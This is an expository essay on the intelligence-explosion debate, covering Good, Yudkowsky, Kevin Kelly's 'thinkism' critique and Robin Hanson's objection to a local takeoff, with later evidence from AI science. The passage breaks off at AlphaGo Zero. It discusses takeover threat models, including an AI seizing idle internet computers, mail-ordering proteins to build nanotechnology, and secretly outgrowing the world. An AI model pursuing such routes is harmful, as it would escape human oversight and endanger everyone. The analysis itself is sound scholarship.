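# Kevin Kelly's "Thinkism" and Robin Hanson's Doubts About a Local Intelligence Explosion

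## The scenario that Kelly and Hanson rejected

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI, with each gain making the next easier, until machines far exceed human ability. The idea goes back to the 1950s. By 2008, a small group of writers and researchers had developed it into a fairly definite forecast that soon after someone built an AI of roughly human ability, it would redesign itself, surpass everyone on Earth and start to remake the physical world, perhaps within days.

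In the autumn of that year, Kevin Kelly and Robin Hanson independently published objections. Kelly, a technology writer and the founding executive editor of *Wired*, posted his on his website on 29 September 2008. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued his in November and December on the blog Overcoming Bias, in a long exchange with his co-blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts. The forecast that Kelly and Hanson objected to rests on an older and simpler argument.

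### Good's argument

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already imagined putting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and predicted that an "explosion" would follow. His better-known version dates from 1965. It takes up only a few sentences, and its steps are these:

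1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on. This is the "intelligence explosion", and it would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make".

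The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traced the argument's weak point to an unstated premise, which he named the proportionality thesis. It holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. This could be false. Suppose that a 10 percent gain in one generation of machines allows only a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The improvements would never stop, but they would total only about 21 percent.

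Good's steps also leave two important questions open. One is how long each round of design takes. Chalmers allowed decades for the whole ascent, though he thought years a reasonable guess. The other is who builds the machines, since the steps work equally well with one laboratory or the whole world.

### The loop that history left open

Yudkowsky credited Good with the idea and tried to show why the explosion should be sudden. He began with the history of life. In a post of 23 June 2008, months before the main exchange, he distinguished the processes that do the designing from the things they design. Natural selection designed brains, and brains designed tools, farms and sciences, but these products almost never changed the processes that designed them. Genes rarely changed how natural selection works; sexual reproduction is one of the few exceptions. Scientists still think with the same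 kind of brain that the first farmers had. The person who discovered Bayes's theorem, the mathematical rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence, could not rewire his own brain to follow it.

An AI could close that loop. In his post of 1 December, Yudkowsky gave the example of programmers asking an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories than some existing method X. This is an ordinary programming task for the AI, except that its own memory happens to run on X. If it finds a better method, it can install that method in itself and start the next task with a better memory.

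This is called recursive self-improvement. An AI works on its own design, or its successor's, and that work makes it better at doing more of the same. Yudkowsky used the term more narrowly, for an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking, and he was impatient with people who said that humanity had been improving itself this way ever since it took up farming. People have since used the term more loosely. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even to cases where people still do nearly all the work and AI helps.

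### Interest spent and interest reinvested

To show what closing a loop does to growth, Yudkowsky used a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. With y for the total received, t for the time in years and m for the yearly payment:

y = m·t

The graph is a straight line. Now let the owner use every payment to buy more bonds. What comes in each year then depends on how much has come in already, so m becomes a rate of interest and the equation changes its form:

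dy/dt = m·y

The left-hand side is the speed at which y grows. Apart from a constant for the starting sum, the solution is y = e^(m·t), so y grows exponentially. This happens only because the owner has connected the output to the input, since the bonds are no better than before.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, uses a dialogue to show that a single reinvestment is not enough. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys one $10,000 bond, collects $500 a year in interest and spends that too. His total earnings still climb in a straight line, only half a percent steeper than before, though he thinks he has discovered compound interest. If he instead put $100,000 into bonds at 5 percent and reinvested four fifths of the interest, his holding would grow by 4 percent a year and pass $700,000 in fifty years. Yudkowsky's test for a strong loop is to imagine the man receiving an unexpected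 $10,000 and ask whether his later income rises much as a result.

Yudkowsky applied the same test to computer chips. Chip engineers use computers, and one of his readers took this to mean that chip progress already sped itself up. Yudkowsky doubted that the effect was strong. He guessed that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel's engineers might achieve the next doubling of chip speed in seventeen months instead of eighteen. A commenter told him he was wrong about how much computing chip design needs. But if the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they design, every doubling of chip speed would also double the speed of the engineers. The first doubling would take eighteen months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and infinitely many would fit into three years. The equation is dy/dt = e^y, where y is the time the engineers have experienced, and its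 solution reaches infinity in a finite time.

Yudkowsky did not believe in the infinity, because physics limits computation, and he called the whole scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". The scenario also covers only faster minds, whereas he cared about better ones.

### "Flatline or FOOM"

The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months. The debaters used the nickname "foom" for a very fast takeoff that starts inside a single project. Yudkowsky had in mind a takeoff lasting hours or weeks, and a resulting AI clever enough to do in that time what would take people decades.

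He expected a self-improving AI either to foom or to get almost nowhere, and he explained why by comparing it to a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 others, the reaction dies away, but a slight increase to 1.0006 makes it keep growing.

Weakly self-improving programs already existed. An optimizing compiler, which translates other programs into faster machine code, might make itself 50 percent faster by compiling its own code, but only once. Eurisko, an early AI program, could revise its own rules of thumb, and the improved rules produced a few more improvements before the process stalled. Yudkowsky thought that a young AI would stall in the same way, and that its programmers would have to keep improving it until its own improvements were large enough to set off further ones. After that, it would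 improve too fast for them to keep up. Progress at a pace that people could comfortably follow would require diminishing returns of just the right strength, a narrow range that he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

Two factors made Yudkowsky expect an even steeper jump. First, the AI might suddenly gain access to a large store of resources, such as the many poorly defended computers on the internet, and take them all at once. Second, evolution seemed to have hit no barrier on the way to human intelligence. Under roughly constant selection pressure, hominid brains improved at a steady or slightly rising rate. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of human size, and it did not need a hundred times the chimpanzee's computing power. Brains that stayed the same then produced technology that grew exponentially or faster. If that technology began to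 improve the intelligence that produced it, Yudkowsky argued, it would be very odd if the result moved at a human pace. He conceded that deliberate redesign might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had not.

He also warned readers that he did not think solving such equations would yield "anything like a description of a self-improving AI". He drew one qualitative point from them, that the future contains a feedback loop the past lacked, so past growth rates are a poor guide to it.

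The warning was justified, because the equations alone do not make the keyhole narrow. Ord works through the general form dA/dt = k·A^r, where A is the AI's ability and r measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, ability becomes infinite in a finite time. But every value between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither stalls nor explodes; r = ½, for example, makes ability rise with the square of time. The claim that the keyhole is narrow therefore depends on Yudkowsky's reading of evolution and human history, which is much more open to dispute than the mathematics.

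Smooth equations also leave out the time each trip around the loop takes. Ord shows that if this time cannot fall below some minimum, even huge gains per trip cannot produce the vertical line, although growth may still outrun any exponential. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) put the minimum at about three months for training a new leading AI model, less for adjusting a finished model, and years for building a new chip factory. The AI that Yudkowsky described in 2008 had no such waits, because it edited its own code.

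### Proteins by post

A mind that improves itself in isolation has not yet affected the world. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the Singularity Institute's aim as lowering the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, so the institute had to explain how such a mind would affect the world. An essay on its website, "Why Work Toward the Singularity", sketched an explanation ("the singularity" is another common name for the explosion and what comes after it). Kelly (2008) quoted the passage in *Thinkism* as the scenario he did not believe.

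In the sketch, an AI smarter than any human takes over all the idle computing power on the internet within hours. A few hours later it has solved protein folding for artificial proteins, so it can predict the shape a newly designed chain of amino acids will fold into. It emails rush orders for such chains to a dozen commercial laboratories, and the parcels arrive two days later. Mixed together, the proteins assemble themselves into a tiny machine that responds to sound and can build more advanced nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules).

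Yudkowsky himself suggested the same route in his post of 1 December, including custom proteins that he expected to arrive within seventy-two hours of being ordered over the internet.

Kelly imagined the AI appearing on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who had made the singularity famous and hoped to live to see it. Kelly expected "not much" to happen the next day.

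### Three links

The full forecast joins three claims, and a person can accept any of them without the others:

- **Thinking produces better AI.** A capable enough AI designs a more capable one, which does the same in turn.
- **Better AI produces power over the physical world.** Superior intelligence turns quickly into cures, machines or weapons.
- **All this happens inside one project.** A single AI and its makers pass everyone else before anyone can catch up.

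Good argued for the claim about better AI but largely assumed the physical power. Chalmers shows why the physical power needs a separate argument. Programming ability may well improve itself, since a better programmer can write a program that programs better still. Most abilities people care about, such as doing science or taking over the world, do not improve themselves this way, and they will explode only to the extent that they rise with an ability that does.

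Kelly aimed at this claim about physical power. His reason, in brief, was that experiments take time however fast anyone thinks.

Hanson doubted that a single project would set off an intelligence explosion, a scenario for which he later coined the phrase "local explosion". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of the typical case, in which one AI and a small team, with resources that are tiny by world standards, find a big innovation in software architecture. During the debate itself, Hanson tried to restate Yudkowsky's argument that a system that grows faster must win in the end, however far behind it starts, so with a large enough advantage one computer could go within days from less than human intelligence to taking over the world. Yudkowsky replied with his own formulation, about curves that come out either flat or explosive.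 His basic reason for expecting the early rounds to stay in one place was that nobody can rewrite human brains, so the first improvements can spread rapidly only within the AI. Hanson answered that ability builds up from countless small improvements spread across an economy. Yudkowsky remarked that Hanson was unusual in objecting to "local", since most critics objected to "fast".

Neither critic doubted that machines might surpass people. Kelly saw nothing in the universe to prevent a machine as smart as a human, thought a smarter one probable, and considered it very possible that one would emerge by 2045 or long before. He thought Google would most likely build it. Hanson thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that almost nothing in history could match its impact. He also accepted that change could be fast, projecting from earlier jumps in growth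 that the world economy might double every week to every month after the next one.

Hanson found a more specific scenario implausible, in which a single AI, programmed directly rather than copied from a human brain, would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. On 18 November he put the chance of this at less than 1 percent and guessed that Yudkowsky would put it at more than 10 percent.

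## Kelly's objection: thinking cannot replace experiments

Kelly wrote that the idea of an overnight transformation came from "a confusion between intelligence and work". The Singularity Institute's essay had remarked that even humans could probably overcome the remaining difficulties, given hundreds of years to think. Kelly objected to the belief behind this remark, that anyone who thinks about a problem cleverly enough will solve it, and he called the belief "thinkism". His argument in *Thinkism* runs roughly as follows:

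1. To cure cancer or stop ageing, someone must first find out how the body works.
2. The existing scientific literature does not contain enough data to settle this, and thinking about what the missing data might be does not supply them.
3. The missing data must come from experiments. On living things these take days, months or years, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed.
4. A simulated cell can run much faster than a real one, but scientists must test the simulation against real cells, which again takes calendar time.
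5. So even a superhuman AI will make no instant discoveries in the minute, hour, day or year of its arrival.

Kelly also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that no AI could read the records of past nuclear experiments and produce working fusion in a day. More money or more robots might shorten the years it takes to build a collider, but they can't make a person age faster.

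### A strong claim and a weak one

Kelly made two claims without separating them. The stronger is that no amount of thought will ever be enough to solve problems like ageing. The weaker is that the physical world "will often set [AIs'] pace of innovations".

Bayes's theorem shows when the strong claim is true. For two rival hypotheses A and B, and a body of data D:

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

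The left-hand side is how many times more probable A is than B after seeing the data. The last factor is the same ratio before seeing the data. If A and B predict the existing data equally well, the middle factor is 1 and the data leave the odds unchanged. A cleverer mind may work out the predictions more accurately, or think of a hypothesis C that nobody had considered. But if two hypotheses differ only in what they predict for a collision that no machine has yet produced, someone has to build a machine that produces it to test them against each other.

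The weak claim is a matter of arithmetic. Let w be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for the world, and let thinking become s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

However large s becomes, this never exceeds 1/w. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates it with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, but no vehicle can cut it below an hour, because the shopping itself takes that long.

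Kelly never put a number on w. He had "no doubt" that a superhuman AI could accelerate science, hoped that it would do so significantly, and expected it to ask questions that no human would. He also suggested that thinking may be only a small part of science. Infinitely fast thinking would speed science up by 11 percent if thinking takes up a tenth of the time, and tenfold if waiting takes up a tenth. Kelly told his readers that they could relax, which is reasonable advice in the first case but not in the second.

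### Kelly's later views

Kelly still makes this argument but has become more generous about simulations. His *Wired* essay *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017), better known by its subtitle "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", disputed five assumptions behind the fear of superintelligence. He mainly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He also rejected the assumption that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems, which he again called thinkism.

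Kelly wrote *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* as a memo in November 2024 and published it on his blog, The Technium, in August 2025. He argued that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially, since each modest gain in reasoning took exponentially more data and computing power. He also thought acting in the physical world would matter far more than answering questions, and that organisations would need five to ten years to absorb even the AI they already had. "We have time," he concluded. His view of the pace has since shifted, and in 2026 he wrote that language models were getting better by the month.

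He has also reissued *Thinkism* on his Substack newsletter with the argument unchanged. He probably did so in 2025, because an image hosted by Substack appeared in the copy on his own site that November. Yet in *Latent Space as a New Medium*, a 2026 essay on The Technium, he expected simulations inside AI models to "quickly substitute for initial experiments" and so accelerate science. The word "initial" is consistent with his old point about testing, but he gave simulations much less credit in 2008. In another 2026 essay, he predicted that AI would speed up most scientific and technical fields, including robotics. He also described his bet that robots would not beat the best human basketball players by 2040. One of his reasons was that engineers have already spent a century improving electric motors.

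### How much the existing data contain

Kelly's critics have mostly started with his claim that the data are missing. Yudkowsky had argued the opposite four months before Kelly's essay, in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, a humanity with an average IQ of 140 finds a message in the flickering of the stars. People work out the physics of the senders' world from a handful of images that arrive years apart, and they eventually outwit the senders. Yudkowsky used the story to argue that people extract only a tiny part of the information in their observations. He wrote that a perfect reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as one possible explanation by the third frame.

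He said the theory might not be the favoured explanation. At the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton are about one part in a billion, which no webcam can detect. A sufficiently brilliant observer could therefore think of the theory by watching the apple, but could not use the footage to show that Newton was wrong.

*Think Twice* (2013), a direct reply to Kelly, gives historical examples of unused knowledge. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded one flew in 1783. An Assyrian lens survives from about 2,700 years ago, yet nobody discovered cells until the seventeenth century. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device of around 100 BC with some thirty bronze gears, had no equal for more than 1,400 years. If the parts were available for so long, people must have lacked the ideas for using them.

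That inference is fair for the balloon but weaker for the gears. The essay concedes that a society may need a certain size and stability before it can make such gears. A balloon-maker also has to try out fabrics and fires. Still, these cases show that people can miss a good idea for centuries, and an AI that reads everything might collect many such ideas at once.

The essay's other evidence is a portrait of Napoleon reduced to 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits, which half of the people in one study recognised. They could recognise him from so few bits only because they had seen Napoleon before and already had a great deal of data in memory.

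Yudkowsky and Soares use the history of general relativity in a similar way. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun and confirmed that gravity bends light as Einstein had predicted. If Anyone Builds It calls the wait for this test unnecessary, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. They think scientists insist on new observations partly because they do not trust themselves to judge old ones fairly, and that a better reasoner would not need to. They seem right about the eclipse, but the oddity in Mercury's orbit was known only because generations of astronomers had measured the planet's position.

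Kelly overstated his case when he wrote that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions from the existing literature, because he could not know how much that literature implies. His claim holds for questions that need a measurement nobody has made yet, and the replies do not show how many questions about ageing are of that kind.

### Fewer rounds, shorter rounds

Even if experiments are necessary, they need not be as slow as they are now. When each round of experiments has to wait for the last, the total time is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the length of a round. Kelly expected immortality to take "many generations of experiments on living organisms", so he was assuming many slow rounds.

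Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, and it describes a laboratory robot that tests 1,536 chemical samples at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a fast thinker can combine several tests in one, accepting tangled results because it can easily untangle them. It can also build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. Human engineers already behave a little like this. They release unfinished software and fix it later, but they spend years planning a space probe and load it with instruments because they cannot easily send another.

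Shortening a round is harder. Yudkowsky and Soares propose replacing slow tests with quicker ones that are just as reliable, or engineering a single bacterium that makes every drug the AI wants to try, so it doesn't have to order each one from a laboratory. *Think Twice* proposes chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes at higher speed. All this may be possible, but mice still take two or three years to grow old, however many are studied at once and however fast the AI thinks. In the essay's scenario, minds run ten million times faster than ours, so a one-day experiment would seem to them to last about 27,000 years.

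The best answer to this part of Kelly's argument is that scientists need to check each part of a simulation against the real thing only once, as *Think Twice* points out. Kelly was right that this check takes calendar time, but afterwards they can use the part at full speed. Engineers no longer build a trial bridge for every bridge. The essay also questions whether stopping ageing requires a full understanding of the cell, since repairing damage faster than it builds up might be enough.

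Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Human Genome Project as an example of clever people reducing their own bottlenecks. It took thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen and finished $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the last two years thanks to better methods. But thirteen years is still a long time, so the example also supports Kelly's objection. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that experiments may constrain an AI, and claim only that the constraint is much weaker than it looks. *Think Twice* likewise calls experiments "certainly necessary", so nobody in this exchange defends thinkism as Kelly defined it.

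### Amodei's tenfold estimate

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tried to say how weak the constraint is. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), his essay on what AI could do for the world, he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner and works ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He then asks how much more one gets by adding intelligence when everything else stays the same, which economists would call a question about marginal returns.

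In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei names five limits on what intelligence can achieve: cells, animals and machines work at their own speed; some data do not exist; some systems are too chaotic to predict; laws and habits slow people down; and physical laws forbid some things outright. He thinks intelligence can find ways around most of these in time, though not around the laws of physics. He estimates that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10.

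By the formula above, research can speed up tenfold only if waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the time research now takes. The figure of ten is an informed guess, but Amodei thinks it is achievable because much of biology's progress comes from a few powerful techniques, perhaps one a year, and people often find them later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to see that it could edit genes. *Think Twice* makes the same argument using lenses, which are a weaker example.

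Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) explains why better figures are scarce. People have studied how capable AI might become far more than they have studied how hard particular technologies are to develop. Epoch, a research group, proposes choosing one technology, specifying the number and speed of AI workers, and then estimating how long development would take. To defend this kind of forecasting, it cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. Epoch admits that it picked a successful forecast. The example also supports Kelly, because Tsiolkovsky's calculation was correct but it still took 41 years for a rocket to reach space.

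### Fields where the answer needs no new measurement

Since 2008, AI has become good enough at research that we can test some of this. Kelly's argument implies that progress should be fastest where w is close to zero. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a mathematician needs no laboratory and a computer can check a formal proof far faster than anyone can run an experiment on a living thing.

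*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder posted on LessWrong in early December 2026, analyzes the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most often. Of these, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a full year was four. Believers in an intelligence explosion expected this speed from machine thought, but it is not evidence against Kelly, because all his examples came from the laboratory sciences.

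Existing data can also answer some questions in biology. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Researchers had already sequenced the DNA, so the search could run as fast as the computers allowed. The databases did not record what the system does in a living cell, and its function was still unknown in early October.

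People disagree about how much of the credit belongs to Claude. CNN reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic told *The New York Times* in September that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

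AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, is the clearest case of a simulation that biologists can use in place of an experiment. In 2020 it predicted the folded shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. Measuring a single protein's shape can take a laboratory months or years. Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, recalls that Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, alongside David Baker, a pioneer of protein design. But AlphaFold was trained on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined by experiment and deposited in a public archive since 1971.

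Designing a new protein is harder than predicting the shape of an existing one, and it still involves laboratory testing. In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate*, Chai Discovery (2025) used its model Chai-2 to design antibodies, proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 52 targets, and tested at most 20 designs for each. About 16 percent of the designs attached as intended, more than a hundred times the success rate of earlier computational methods. A single round lasting about two weeks produced at least one working antibody for half of the targets. Researchers had often screened thousands or millions of candidates for the same purpose, so AI has made the rounds of testing fewer and much smaller. But about five in six designs failed, and researchers couldn't tell which until they tested them, whereas the AI in the mail-order scenario gets its proteins right the first time.

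### A drug found with AI

Kelly expected the longest delays in medicine, and rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, gives an idea of how long they can be. Insilico Medicine found the drug with AI, and took about 18 months to go from choosing a biological target to naming a candidate drug in early 2021. On 9 September 2026, the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. Its announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), calls this the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

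The whole path would then take ten to eleven years. If the AI had found the molecule in an afternoon, it would have saved about a seventh of that time.

Biology accounts for only some of the remaining time. Lung capacity declines slowly in this disease, so trials usually follow each patient for about a year. The US regulator then commonly takes six to twelve months to review a finished application. If rentosertib follows this pattern, one to two of the three or four years would be spent recruiting patients, running hospitals and analysing results. Kelly's point about slow metabolism applies to the year of observation. The rest depends on money, staff and rules, which people could change but a clever AI could not change by thinking.

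Better thinking can shorten a trial indirectly, by producing a better drug. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the drug's average effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A drug that works twice as well therefore needs a quarter as many patients. Amodei makes the same point in words when he blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work.

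Even a very effective drug needs a large trial to reveal rare side effects. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, a trial has to treat about 3,000 people. If the side effect takes two years to appear, the trial has to follow them for two years.

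## Hanson's objection: one project cannot outgrow the rest of the world

Hanson's objection, unlike Kelly's, would still hold if experiments took no time, because a project that takes over the world has to improve faster than everyone else combined, and everyone else would have instant experiments too.

Hanson made the case most clearly in "I Still Don't Get Foom", a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias. He had just read *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI would probably go from human level to far beyond it within years at most, and perhaps within minutes. Bostrom expected that the first project to get there would rule the world alone, unless projects had joined forces beforehand. Hanson complained that the book's 300 pages hardly touched on how one project could get so far ahead.

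### Thousands of small improvements

Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean only the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. A brain does these tasks by combining modules, specialised parts that evolution refined over a very long time, and software combines modules that programmers wrote. If he is right, improving any single module would not make a mind much better overall. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and a system much better at inventing things across that range needs much better modules. Hanson thought this was far too much work for a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons.

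The rest of the world is meanwhile improving its own modules. A team that finds an improvement usually sells it, which funds its next project and lets others build on the result. A spillover is the spread of one project's improvements to others, whether by sale, publication, copying or staff changing jobs. Hanson asked "what exactly gives one small project such a huge advantage" that it can innovate faster than all the others combined.

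Yudkowsky's feedback loop alone is not enough to overcome this objection. Better software may well make it easier to write better software, but it does so for programmers everywhere. The project gains on the rest of the world only if the loop is much stronger inside the project. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it would lose the revenue it needs to grow.

Hanson considered other advantages the project might have. It might find a brilliant architecture, or overall system design, but in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another, whereas getting many details right mattered a great deal. The project might specialise in innovation itself, but he doubted that anyone can be much better at learning in general without being better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning. Digital minds have advantages over brains,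 but all the world's other software shares them.

Hanson made one exception, for copying a human brain into a computer. If engineers learned to do this, a great deal of intelligence might move into machines suddenly, because a copy that almost works is of little use.

Hanson's evidence that innovation comes in small pieces is mostly historical. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he cites the best railway locomotive in each year since about 1800. Its speed and efficiency rose unevenly, but even the biggest jumps were a small fraction of the total gain.

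### The blacksmith and the city

Hanson asks readers to imagine someone in the year 1000 who has heard that a powerful thing called "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal. They might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it around the town square until everyone bows down. We find this silly because we know that industry needed thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places. Hanson thinks the idea of one project inventing a superintelligence is silly for the same reason.

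*Is The City-ularity Near?*, a 2010 post on Overcoming Bias, compares minds to cities. Land around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how people had organised themselves on it, and nobody fully understands why that organisation works. Yet nobody worries that someone will find a deep theory of cities, use it to design a far better one, and grow rich enough to conquer everybody else. Cities work well when people get lots of details right, and a designer who starts from nothing rarely knows which changes are good. Hanson thinks the same is true of minds.

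None of this rules out much faster growth for the world as a whole. In his 2023 restatement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expects the world to shift to such growth over roughly a decade, some time in the next few centuries. He compares this shift to the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thinks all three sped up growth mainly by improving how people share innovations, and that each spread its gains more equally than the one before.

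The history of industry is less reassuring than Hanson suggests. Industry began in Britain, which had about 1 percent of the world's people, and for a time Britain had enormous power over the rest. But its lead took decades to build, and other countries copied its machines.

### Ten doublings in four weeks

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small project starts with 0.1 percent of the world's capacity to get things done and has four weeks to match the rest of the world. It must grow about a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), or one every 2.8 days. By Hanson's figure, the world economy takes about 15 years to double, so the project must grow nearly 2,000 times faster than the world.

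If the world economy doubled every four weeks, which Hanson thinks could happen one day, the project would need eleven doublings in that time, so it would have to grow only about eleven times faster than the world. That seems much less absurd, but the project would still have to find ten doublings' worth of improvements that nobody else gets.

The number of doublings needed also depends on the project's starting share. A project with 1 percent of world capacity needs between six and seven, and one with 10 percent needs just over three. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest against a small team in a basement, and much weaker against a company that controls a large part of the world's computing power.

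In the debate, Hanson guessed that Yudkowsky's scenario required some sixty doublings in about a week. Yudkowsky answered that the AI might take years to reach a critical point, and would then improve by a factor of between a hundred and a million, or about seven to twenty doublings, before it had nanotechnology. He added that a foom lasting two years would serve his argument just as well. Ten doublings in two years is about one every ten weeks. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

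### Why improvements might stay in one place

Yudkowsky's main reply was that AIs would find it hard to trade improvements. In his post of 3 December 2008, he pointed out that the AI programs of the time shared almost nothing they had learned. A programmer could get a database of old chess games but could not buy another program's understanding of chess. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time will each store the idea differently, and if their designs also differ, translating between them may take more work than learning about apples from scratch. An AI can also change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with different code. Only AIs that already understood AI theory could trade such changes well, and Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to begin before any AI reached that stage.

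He also doubted that AIs could divide the work among specialists. A biologist relies on abilities that are useful in many other jobs, so an AI that could do only a biologist's work would be like an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs.

Even if AIs shared their improvements, people could not install them. Yudkowsky compared humanity in such an economy to a country that nobody can invest in and that cannot adopt new technology. This makes Hanson's objection less reassuring, since people might fall behind all the AIs even if no single AI outgrew the others.

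Yudkowsky also thought that the rest of the world was a weaker competitor than its size suggests. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that human minds combine inefficiently. One of his examples is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov won against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Chess suits his argument because one person can choose a move alone, but no single person, however gifted, could make a modern computer chip.

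In the debate he had guessed that scientists could do the thinking part of their work at least a thousand times faster if they put all their effort into the key insights, instead of false leads, silly ideas and trips to the bathroom. A thousandfold speedup is about ten doublings, as many as the project in the illustration needs. The AI could also reinvest its gains quickly. If it got 0.1 percent better every hour, it would be more than 6,000 times better after a year, so it has little reason to wait for anything slower.

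Hanson answered in "What Core Argument?" that the flaws in human thinking show that improvements exist, but not that one project could find many of them quickly. He wrote that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. In "Foom Debate, Again" (February 2013), he added that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the past few million years, while growth had sped up greatly and permanently only three times. An AI's ability to redesign itself is one more such factor, and most of them do not cause an explosion.

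Yudkowsky complained that in such arguments everyone picks a favourite comparison and then refuses to look at how the new thing works. Three cases are very few, and Hanson himself called them a weak guide. None of them involved a mind that could rewrite itself. But Yudkowsky still had to explain why this ability would help one project so much more than its rivals, and his best explanation was the difficulty of trading between designs.

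### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions had learned from the games of human experts, but this one began with only the rules and played 4.9 million games against itself. After three days, it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million games.

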